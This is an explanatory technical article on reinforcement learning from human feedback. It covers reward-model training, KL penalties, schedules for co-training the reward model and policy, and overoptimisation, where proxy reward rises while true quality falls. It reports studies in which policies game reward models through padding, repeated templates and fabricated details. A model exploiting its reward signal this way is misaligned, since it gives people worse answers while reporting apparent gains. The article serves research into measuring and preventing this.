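# Reward model co-training and proxy divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback

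## The reward model, the policy and three ways to schedule their training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down a rule for a good answer but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one. The language model being trained is called the policy. A second network, the reward model, learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers then train the policy to raise the reward model's score. Because the score is only a prediction, it can keep rising while the answers get worse. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether developers update the reward model as the policy changes, and on what data they use to update it.

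*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step method that most later work starts from. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these (about 13,000 prompts) to get a starting policy. The contractors then ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to train the policy to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers keep an unchanged copy of the starting policy, called the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has moved during training.

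### One prompt through the pipeline

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take their running example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" One answer read, in full, "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The participant preferred the longer answer. (Here the two answers came from different models. In RLHF both usually come from the policy itself or a close relative.)

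The training data records the prompt, the two answers and which one won, but not the participant's reason. The participant may have chosen the winner for its correct name, its warning or its fuller sentence, and the record would be the same. The winning answer may not be good, either. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, that both answers in a pair may be wrong, and that the label still carries information if one is less wrong. Developers accept such limited feedback because richer feedback is less reliable. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent numerical grades, while comparisons were almost as useful as numerical grades on synthetic tasks.

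The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. It takes in a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. To turn two scores into a prediction about people, RLHF borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

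Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.5. Because the difference is 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73 per cent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Only differences count, so a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and developers have to fix the scale by convention. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's answers. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

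Training the reward model means making the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With the scores above, the loss is 0.31. If the reward model had scored the two answers the other way round, it would have given the observed choice a probability of 27 per cent, for a loss of 1.31. Each update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, in proportion to one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 when the model was right and 0.73 when it was wrong. A pair that the model already separates correctly by 3 points (a probability of 95 per cent, a loss of 0.05) changes the scores very little.

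Now the policy's turn. It receives a prompt, writes an answer of its own, and gets back the reward model's score. No person reads this answer. PPO then changes the policy's weights so that answers with high scores become more probable, in small steps to keep training stable. Most developers subtract a penalty from the score first, so that what the policy maximises, on average over its own answers, is

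$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference policy. If training has made an answer eight times as probable as it was under the reference policy, the logarithm is 2.08, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.21 of its reward. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate.

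The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy favours answers with higher rewards. As Liu and colleagues explain, the policy that maximises this objective takes each answer's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers half the time each, with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5 as before, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 73 per cent of the time, which is also how often the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people would choose it. At $\beta = 0.5$ the figure is 88 per cent, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is above 99.99 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ would amplify the reward model's preference just as much if the model were wrong about which answer was better.

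For the policy at $\beta = 0.5$, the KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 nats. Exchanging the two policies in the formula gives 0.43. Because of this asymmetry, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls "KL distance" a colloquial term. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the answers varied and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are still valid. In their style tasks, the penalty also kept the text coherent, since their labellers judged only style. Researchers disagree about how much protection the penalty gives.

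There is a simpler way to put pressure on a reward model, with no change to the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling the policy writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this procedure has an exact formula if no two answers tie. Rank all possible answers from 0 (lowest score) to 1 (highest), weighting each by how often the policy gives it. A single draw then lands anywhere on the scale with equal probability, and the best of $n$ draws lands at position $u$ with density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of the logarithm of that density over the winning draws is

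$$\text{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence is therefore 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used values of $n$ up to $60{,}000$, which is still only about 10 nats. PPO needs a much larger KL divergence for the same gain, so KL figures for PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling are not comparable.

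### Proxy reward, gold reward and true quality

The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on. Developers want true quality, meaning how good the answers are by the standard that the training was meant to serve. Nobody can measure true quality directly during an experiment, and paying people to judge enough answers at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by holding the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project fixed and treating its score, the gold reward, as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels, and the policy trained against the smaller models. An experimenter can compute the gold reward for any answer at any point in the run.

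Gold reward is not the same as true quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures how a reward model differs from the labels it learned from, but not how those labels differ from what people want. A policy that misleads its human labellers would score well in such an experiment if the gold reward model had learned the labellers' mistakes.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward rises while gold reward or true quality falls, usually after a period in which all of them improved. The South African example suggests how this could happen. If preferred answers in the training data often include a warning to check recent sources, the reward model may learn to reward the warning itself. The policy at first gains reward by being careful about facts that change, and later by attaching warnings to every answer, even those about fixed facts such as the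 boiling point of water. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can score well on prompts that were not in its training data, but the score measures the wrong thing.

### Three schedules

Developers can respond to this by limiting how far the policy moves, by changing the reward model, or both. The choice shows up in the order in which the two models train. The simplest order uses a frozen reward model:

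1. Sample pairs of answers from the reference policy and ask people to compare them.
2. Train the reward model on the comparisons, then fix its weights.
3. Train the policy against it, and stop at some chosen point.

Once policy training begins, only the policy changes and no new labels are collected. Ziegler and colleagues called this offline data collection and noted that it makes training much simpler to run.

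Retraining in rounds repeats the whole cycle. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it out as an algorithm:

1. Sample pairs of answers from the latest policy and collect labels for them.
2. Combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or discard the old ones.
3. Train a new reward model from the same initial checkpoint as before.
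4. Train the policy against it to the end of the run, then go back to the start.

The reward model is fixed within a round and changes between rounds. People, or a gold reward model in some experiments, label answers from the current policy. The procedure does not specify whether each round's policy starts from the previous one or from the original checkpoint. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their reward-model and policy steps could repeat in this way, although most of their comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, as of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training.

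Co-training updates both models within the same run:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the policy's weights change.
2. Some of those answers receive labels.
3. The reward model's weights change to fit the labels, and the next batch meets the updated reward model.

In co-training, both the reward model and the policy keep changing. This is unrelated to the older semi-supervised method of the same name, in which two classifiers with different views of the data label examples for each other. Christiano and colleagues trained this way from the start, on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared clips one to two seconds long while the policy went on training, and the reward model learned from the comparisons as they came in. Because the reward kept changing, the researchers chose reinforcement-learning algorithms that could tolerate this.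 *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both models in every training step, on mathematics problems. A rule that checks the final answer picks out a correct solution by the policy, an assistant language model rewrites it so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the reward model is updated once on the pair, with the same logistic loss as above. Problems that yield no valid pair are not used to update the reward model.

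The boundary between these schedules is somewhat blurred. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues ran the policy once, for two million answers, and retrained the reward model from scratch 19 times during that run on all the labels gathered so far. This counts as co-training because the policy's run never restarted, although the reward model was updated only occasionally. They used a formula to schedule label collection, with three quarters of the additional labels due by the halfway point.

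### Stale or drifting

A frozen reward model is trained on the reference policy's answers, but training moves the policy away from those answers. As Wolf and colleagues describe, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike anything in its training data. High accuracy on the original comparisons does not guarantee against this problem, called distribution shift. Its effect varies by task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, 71 per cent of the time labellers preferred the policy whose reward model had received fresh labels over the one whose reward model was frozen. On their simpler task of continuing a text in a given style, fresh labels made no difference.

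*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same shift as its reason for co-training, and updates the reward model before the policy at each iteration so that the scores fit the policy's current output. The quality of the updated reward model depends on its new labels, which can be outside labels from people, a rule or real data, or self-labels from the reward model or the policy. With self-labels, the standard can shift along with the model it is supposed to judge.

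The clearest demonstrations come from experiments without a separate reward model, on reasoning problems with checkable answers. The policy answers each problem many times, and its reward is agreement with its own majority vote. Ding (2026) reports in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that accuracy improves at first, then falls while the reward climbs to its maximum, often until the model gives the same answer to every problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traces a similar collapse to the majority-vote labels. The labels became steadily less accurate before performance dropped, and training stayed stable when the experimenters masked the wrong ones.

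That last result matters for co-training because the policy and its remaining labels kept changing, yet no collapse followed once the errors were removed. To find the errors, the experimenters needed the true answers, which are outside labels. Hong and colleagues' checking rule is a similar resource, and it stays the same however far the two models move. No such rule exists for open-ended questions. Developers can keep an anchor, such as the penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy or a stock of old human comparisons in the reward model's training data, but fresh outside labels mostly have to come from people. In Lambert's example, a small contract for such labels costs about $500,000 and delivers them in weekly batches over six weeks. That pace suits retraining in rounds far better than updating at every step.

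## Measuring whether reward and quality are coming apart

The proxy reward can rise whether the answers are improving or getting worse, so developers need a second measure of quality that was not used in training. Human judgment is the most direct measure, but much of what researchers know about how reward and quality diverge comes from experiments with gold reward models.

### Human ratings of increasingly optimised policies

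*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) made an early measurement using human labellers. The study trained a range of policies to summarise Reddit posts, all against one frozen reward model, and varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ so that some policies drifted much further than others. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions and then declined. Eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences, so people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

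At a KL divergence of about 250 nats, the policy's summaries were clearly degraded. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent followed the same template: someone "stubbornly" does something, followed by a row of question marks and a plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The project's final policies stayed much closer to their starting point, at 14 to 18 nats.

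For a less extreme policy, developers can check how often the reward model agrees with people about pairs of answers from that policy. A fall in this agreement is a warning sign only if people's agreement with one another has held up better. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers on 70 per cent of pairs from the policy before reinforcement learning, but on 62 per cent of pairs from the finished policy. The labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 71 to 60 per cent, probably because the finished policy's summaries were closer to each other in quality.

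### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model in place of labellers, which let them measure the whole curve instead of a few points on it. Most of their experiments used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and the prompts from the InstructGPT project. They trained the proxy reward models on 90,000 pairs labelled by the gold model and tested them on another 10,000. The answer with the higher gold reward was always labelled as better, so the labels contained no noise. They then optimised against each proxy with PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

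They plotted gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One formula fitted the results for best-of-n sampling and another fitted those for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast gold reward rises with distance, and $\beta$ describes how fast that gain diminishes. Both depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient, which was zero in most of these runs. When Gao and colleagues did add a KL penalty, it acted much like early stopping.

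The researchers tried several formulas and kept those that fitted, which is a reason for caution. The best-of-n formula is better supported because they chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the results of a later experiment out to about 10 nats followed the curve. They did not test the reinforcement learning formula this way, and it cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. No formula fitted the proxy reward well, although it eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$. A developer therefore cannot predict from the proxy curve where the gold curve will turn.

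### Where the curves peak

Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and putting that back into the formula leaves a simple expression for the height:

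$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With the invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{2.33}$, or about 10.3, where the gold reward is about 3.1.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 225 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |

In this example, the policy achieves more than four fifths of its maximum gain in gold reward within the first quarter of the KL divergence needed to reach the peak. The curve is also flat near the peak. At $d = 15$, the policy has more than twice the KL divergence it had at the peak but has lost only a tenth of its gain, which a small evaluation could easily miss. By $d = 28$, the gold reward is back to its starting value, even though the proxy reward has probably been rising all along.

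The peak's position is very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 10.3 to about 20 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore make much longer training worthwhile, and a stopping point that suited one reward model may be badly wrong for the next.

### Reward model size, data and policy size

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models gave higher gold rewards and let the policy move further before its gold reward peaked. In the reinforcement-learning runs, they could hold $\alpha$ constant across all reward model sizes and attribute the whole improvement to $\beta$, which fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

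More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below it, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a logistic loss, as defined in the previous section, of $\log 2$, or 0.693. In one test, reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686. Going through the same comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 distinct comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to cross the threshold, though the researchers noted that other internal results contradicted this.

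As expected, a policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. More surprisingly, its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, so the larger policy did not appear to exploit the reward model any faster. However, Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

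### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisation methods

KL divergence is a good measure of how far optimisation has gone within one method, but it is misleading when comparing methods. Best-of-n sampling only chooses among answers that the starting policy already gives, and doubling $n$ adds at most 0.69 nats of KL divergence. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

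Much of that movement may have nothing to do with reward. Suppose that the reference policy uses two equivalent phrases equally often and the trained policy always uses one of them. This habit adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence and changes neither reward. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than choosing the best of 1,000 answers does. A policy can also get worse with very little KL divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a run on legal reasoning tasks in which accuracy on 84 held-out problems fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01. (Training software sometimes logs an average per token, or word fragment, which is far smaller than the figure for a whole answer.) Eighty-four problems is a small test, but a developer who relied on a KL limit would have had no reason to check accuracy.

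Proxy reward is a fairer basis for comparing PPO with best-of-n than distance from the initial policy. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured quality by gold reward, except that PPO began with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a higher peak gold reward.

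Even for best-of-n sampling, the usual formula can overstate the KL divergence when answers repeat. If a prompt has only ten equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values in similar cases.

### Replications with newer models

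Experiments with current open models reproduce the gap between proxy and gold reward, but gold reward does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families against proxies from the same two families. Their gold reward was the average of two larger reward models. To express the divergence as a single number, they put proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and calculated

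$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}$$

If the proxy reward has risen by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the proxy gain has no matching gain in the gold reward. An index above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen below its starting level.

After 600 steps, the capture index was between 0.41 and 0.66, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. In one run it was 0.07 at step 50. Gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, so nearly all later gains in proxy reward came without a gain in gold reward. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to their KL penalty. For the pairing with the lowest index, other language models acting as judges still preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting policy's about two thirds of the time. A high capture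 index therefore means only that the proxy reward overstates the benefit of training, not that training did harm.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saw the gold score fall while the proxy score rose. Their reward models read two stories and pick the better one, and the policy trains directly on these choices. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories. In one run, the policy and the proxy judge each had 4 billion parameters. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 according to the proxy judge but fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold judge. The two Elo scales are separate, but the change on each converts into a win rate. The proxy judge would prefer the later stories about 72 per cent of the time, and the gold judge would prefer the earlier ones about 85 per cent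 of the time.

In the same set of experiments, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. This may be compatible with the finding of Gao and colleagues on policy size, despite the apparent conflict, because one result is measured in training steps and the other in KL divergence, and the training methods differ. When the proxy judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, larger policies reached higher gold ratings.

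The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict which judge would train the better policy. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with the other judges reached a higher gold peak. (The margin was clear of statistical noise in five of the eight, and the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained.)

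*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward kept rising with more data, though more and more slowly.

A developer should not wait for one particular quality curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that when a model is optimised against an imperfect proxy, quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or even decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour answers that optimisation can find.

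### What a gold model misses

Comparing a proxy with a gold model can reveal only errors the two models don't share, and a proxy trained on the gold model's labels tends to learn its biases. If both score longer answers above better ones, padding will count as an improvement in the experiment.

Researchers often justify a gold model by how well it agrees with people. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, matched 75 per cent of preferences in its validation data. The gold judge of Raychev and colleagues matched 79 per cent of the preferences implied by Reddit votes. These figures are respectable given how often people disagree, but they were measured on ordinary text. Nobody has checked these gold models on the unusual text that optimisation produces.

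Raychev and colleagues report evidence of the problem in their own experiments. All their models came from the Qwen3 family. When a larger Qwen3 model compared the best policies from the two kinds of proxy judge, it chose the side the gold judge had favoured in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. They also examined the answers and found that, in one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy at its peak gold score opened with the same line. The gold judge could not detect this repetition because it was shown only two stories at a time.

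Wang and colleagues took more precautions. Their two gold models were built on different model families, and the gold reward did not favour longer answers, since the shorter answer won in 56 per cent of the training pairs. Judges from a third family, Gemma 4, agreed with the gold reward on 85 to 86 per cent of test pairs. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91 per cent, but both belong to the same series of reward models, so some of that agreement may come from shared training data.

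### Measuring a real run

In an actual training run there is no gold model that defines the right answer, so developers have to combine several imperfect measurements. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, set aside several hundred prompts that neither the reward model nor the policy will train on. Wang and colleagues used 500 of them every ten steps. Add some prompts aimed at suspected weaknesses.
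2. At regular checkpoints, have the policy answer all of these prompts. Record the proxy reward, the KL divergence and the average length of the answers.
3. Score the same answers with a judge that played no part in training, preferably from another model family and trained on other labels. Put its scores and the proxy's on a common scale and plot both.
4. At several checkpoints, including an early one, ask people to compare the answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Hide which is which and randomise the order.
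5. Read a sample of answers from each checkpoint side by side, looking for repeated phrases and openings.

The targeted prompts matter because averages over ordinary prompts can hide a serious fault. Wang and colleagues asked their Qwen policy about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. It invented details in 83 per cent of cases before reinforcement learning and 97 per cent after training against the Qwen proxy. Few prompts in the standard evaluation set would have exposed this.

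If no independent judge is available, a developer can make one by splitting the human comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. Lambert describes such an experiment by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the held-out one after about 150,000 training samples. This method takes little extra work and catches errors that depend on the particular comparisons in each half, but it misses mistakes the labellers made consistently, since both halves contain them.

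A judge from the policy's own model family can still be useful for tracking a single run. Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored answers from their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations too high relative to gold reward. The bias was present before any optimisation and hardly grew under best-of-n selection. A constant bias cancels out when a developer compares two checkpoints of the same policy, but not when they compare policies from different families.

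Measuring the divergence takes more human comparisons than many published checks use. Eighty comparisons leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Suppose the policy beats the reference answers 60 per cent of the time at one checkpoint and 55 per cent at a later one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall, a developer needs about 1,500 comparisons at each checkpoint. Comparing the two checkpoints' answers directly takes fewer than 800 in total, if the Bradley-Terry model holds. It therefore makes sense to use the fixed reference answers to roughly locate the peak and direct comparisons to decide between the checkpoints near it. Single checkpoints can also mislead. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the gold rating jumped from 414 to 542 in ten steps.

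A falling win rate may reflect stricter labellers rather than a worse policy, because new labellers join and experienced ones gradually shift their standards. To guard against this, Stiennon and colleagues included in most batches some comparisons between a fixed baseline model's summaries and the reference summaries. The baseline's win rate stayed about constant, which suggested that the labellers' standards had also stayed about the same.

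Length needs separate treatment because people and reward models both often favour longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries by editing them. When the edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model did so less than two thirds of the time. To separate length from quality, they fitted a logistic model to the human comparisons:

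$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma \log\frac{\text{length of } A}{\text{length of } B}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two policies and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Setting the last term to zero gives the predicted result for answers of equal length. With this correction, people's preference for the trained models over the reference summaries dropped by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

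Correcting for length can go too far, since a longer summary may cover more of the post and so be better. Developers should report the win rate with and without the correction. The difference between the two matters more as answers get longer. In one of Wang and colleagues' pairings, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens during training, and length statistically accounted for about 30 per cent of the gain in proxy reward that was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

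## Finding out why the reward rises while quality falls

A gap between proxy reward and quality can have several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Doubling the number of comparisons will help if the reward model's errors are random, but it will help much less if the model has learned to reward length because the better answers in the comparisons also happened to be longer.

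Explanations usually start with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is made a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their results using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), who divide the law into four effects. Regressional Goodhart occurs when optimisation selects for noise in the measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the measure worked, and causal Goodhart when it increases a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the measure. Several of these effects can occur in the same run.

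### Selection on noise

Suppose the proxy score $S$ is the true reward $X$ plus an error $Z$ that has nothing to do with it. Both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions, independent of each other, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$, and the error averages zero. An answer with a high score may be good, or it may have a large error in its favour. To find the expected true reward at a given score, split $X$ into a multiple of the score and a remainder, $X = kS + (X - kS)$, and choose $k$ so that the remainder is uncorrelated with the score:

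$$\text{Cov}(X - kS,\, S) = \sigma_X^2 - k(\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}$$

For jointly Gaussian variables, uncorrelated means independent. Knowing the score therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, which keeps its average value of $E[X] - kE[S]$. Adding the two parts back together gives

$$E[X \mid S = s] = E[X] + \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\,\big(s - E[S]\big)$$

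If the error and the true reward have equal variances, $k$ is one half, so a score 2 above the mean predicts a gain in true reward of 1. If the error has four times the variance of the true reward, the same score predicts a gain of 0.4.

Best-of-n sampling shows the effect of increasing optimisation pressure. If both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 4 answers has an average score 1.46 above the mean and an average quality 0.73 above the mean. For the best of 1,000, these figures are 4.58 and 2.29. Only half of the gain in score is real in both cases, but the real gain keeps growing because $k$ is positive whatever the variances are. The same argument applies to the ideal KL-penalised policy, which changes the probability of each answer according to its score alone.

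Gaussian noise can therefore make training improve the answers less than expected, but it cannot make them worse. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment eventually fell, so they conclude that either the errors broke the assumptions or some other effect was at work. The errors may have had heavier tails than a Gaussian, or they may have followed a pattern. A reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same answer, and if a particular phrase triggers a large error, the policy can learn the phrase and use it everywhere.

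If the proxy's error is pure noise, gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in proxy reward from the first steps onwards, so the capture index from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* would stay constant. In one of that study's runs the index rose several-fold, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation there. Where noise does dominate, stopping training early would only give up real gains. The remedy is a more accurate reward model, trained for example on more comparisons or on several people's labels for each pair.

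### Answers unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues illustrate extremal Goodhart with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns that longer is better everywhere, even though this stops being true at some length beyond those in the data.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people compared answers of 50 to 200 words, and quality rises by one point per hundred words up to 300 words, then falls at the same rate. The reward model learns the upward trend and extrapolates it beyond 200 words. A policy that goes from 150 to 300 words gains 1.5 points of both proxy reward and quality. At 450 words, its proxy reward has risen by 3 points, but its quality is back where it started. The labels were all correct, and more comparisons of answers under 200 words would not have revealed the problem.

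Unlike Gaussian noise, this mechanism produces a rise followed by a fall. Gao and colleagues expect it to be the main reason their gold reward curves turned downwards. If so, the slower decline under larger reward models means that those models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. The researchers did not test this interpretation separately, but in other InstructGPT experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed theoretically that, under certain conditions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the features people care about leads to an unlimited loss, whatever the optimisation method.

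A developer can check for distribution shift by having people compare pairs of answers sampled from the current policy, then sorting the pairs by how unusual the answers are, measured by length or by probability under the reference policy. If shift is the cause, the reward model should agree with people about ordinary answers as often as it did before training, and its mistakes should cluster among the unusual ones. A fall in overall agreement is weaker evidence, because people may also agree less with one another about the new answers.

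A developer can address this divergence by keeping the policy within the range where the reward model works, or by collecting labels on the new answers to extend that range.

### Features that only accompany quality

In the example above, extra words improved the answer up to a point. Suppose instead that they never did. Informative answers would still tend to be longer because facts take up space, and people would prefer these answers for their facts. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model trained on these preferences may learn to reward it. The policy can then raise its score by repeating itself.

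Gao and colleagues expect causal Goodhart to look much like noise in their experiments, because selecting for length would make answers longer but no better. If readers dislike padding, however, quality falls as padding increases, and the shape of the curve no longer distinguishes causal Goodhart from distribution shift.

An experiment can separate them. Take answers of ordinary length and pad them without adding information, keeping them within the range of lengths in the training data. If the padded versions score higher but people don't prefer them, the reward model's fault was there before any optimisation began, and on familiar answers. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison of summaries with shorter, improved versions comes close to this test. A statistical link with length, like the one in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, is less informative, because the cause could still be something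 that grows along with length. (If the labellers themselves favour padding, the padding test will find nothing, because the fault is then in the labels.)

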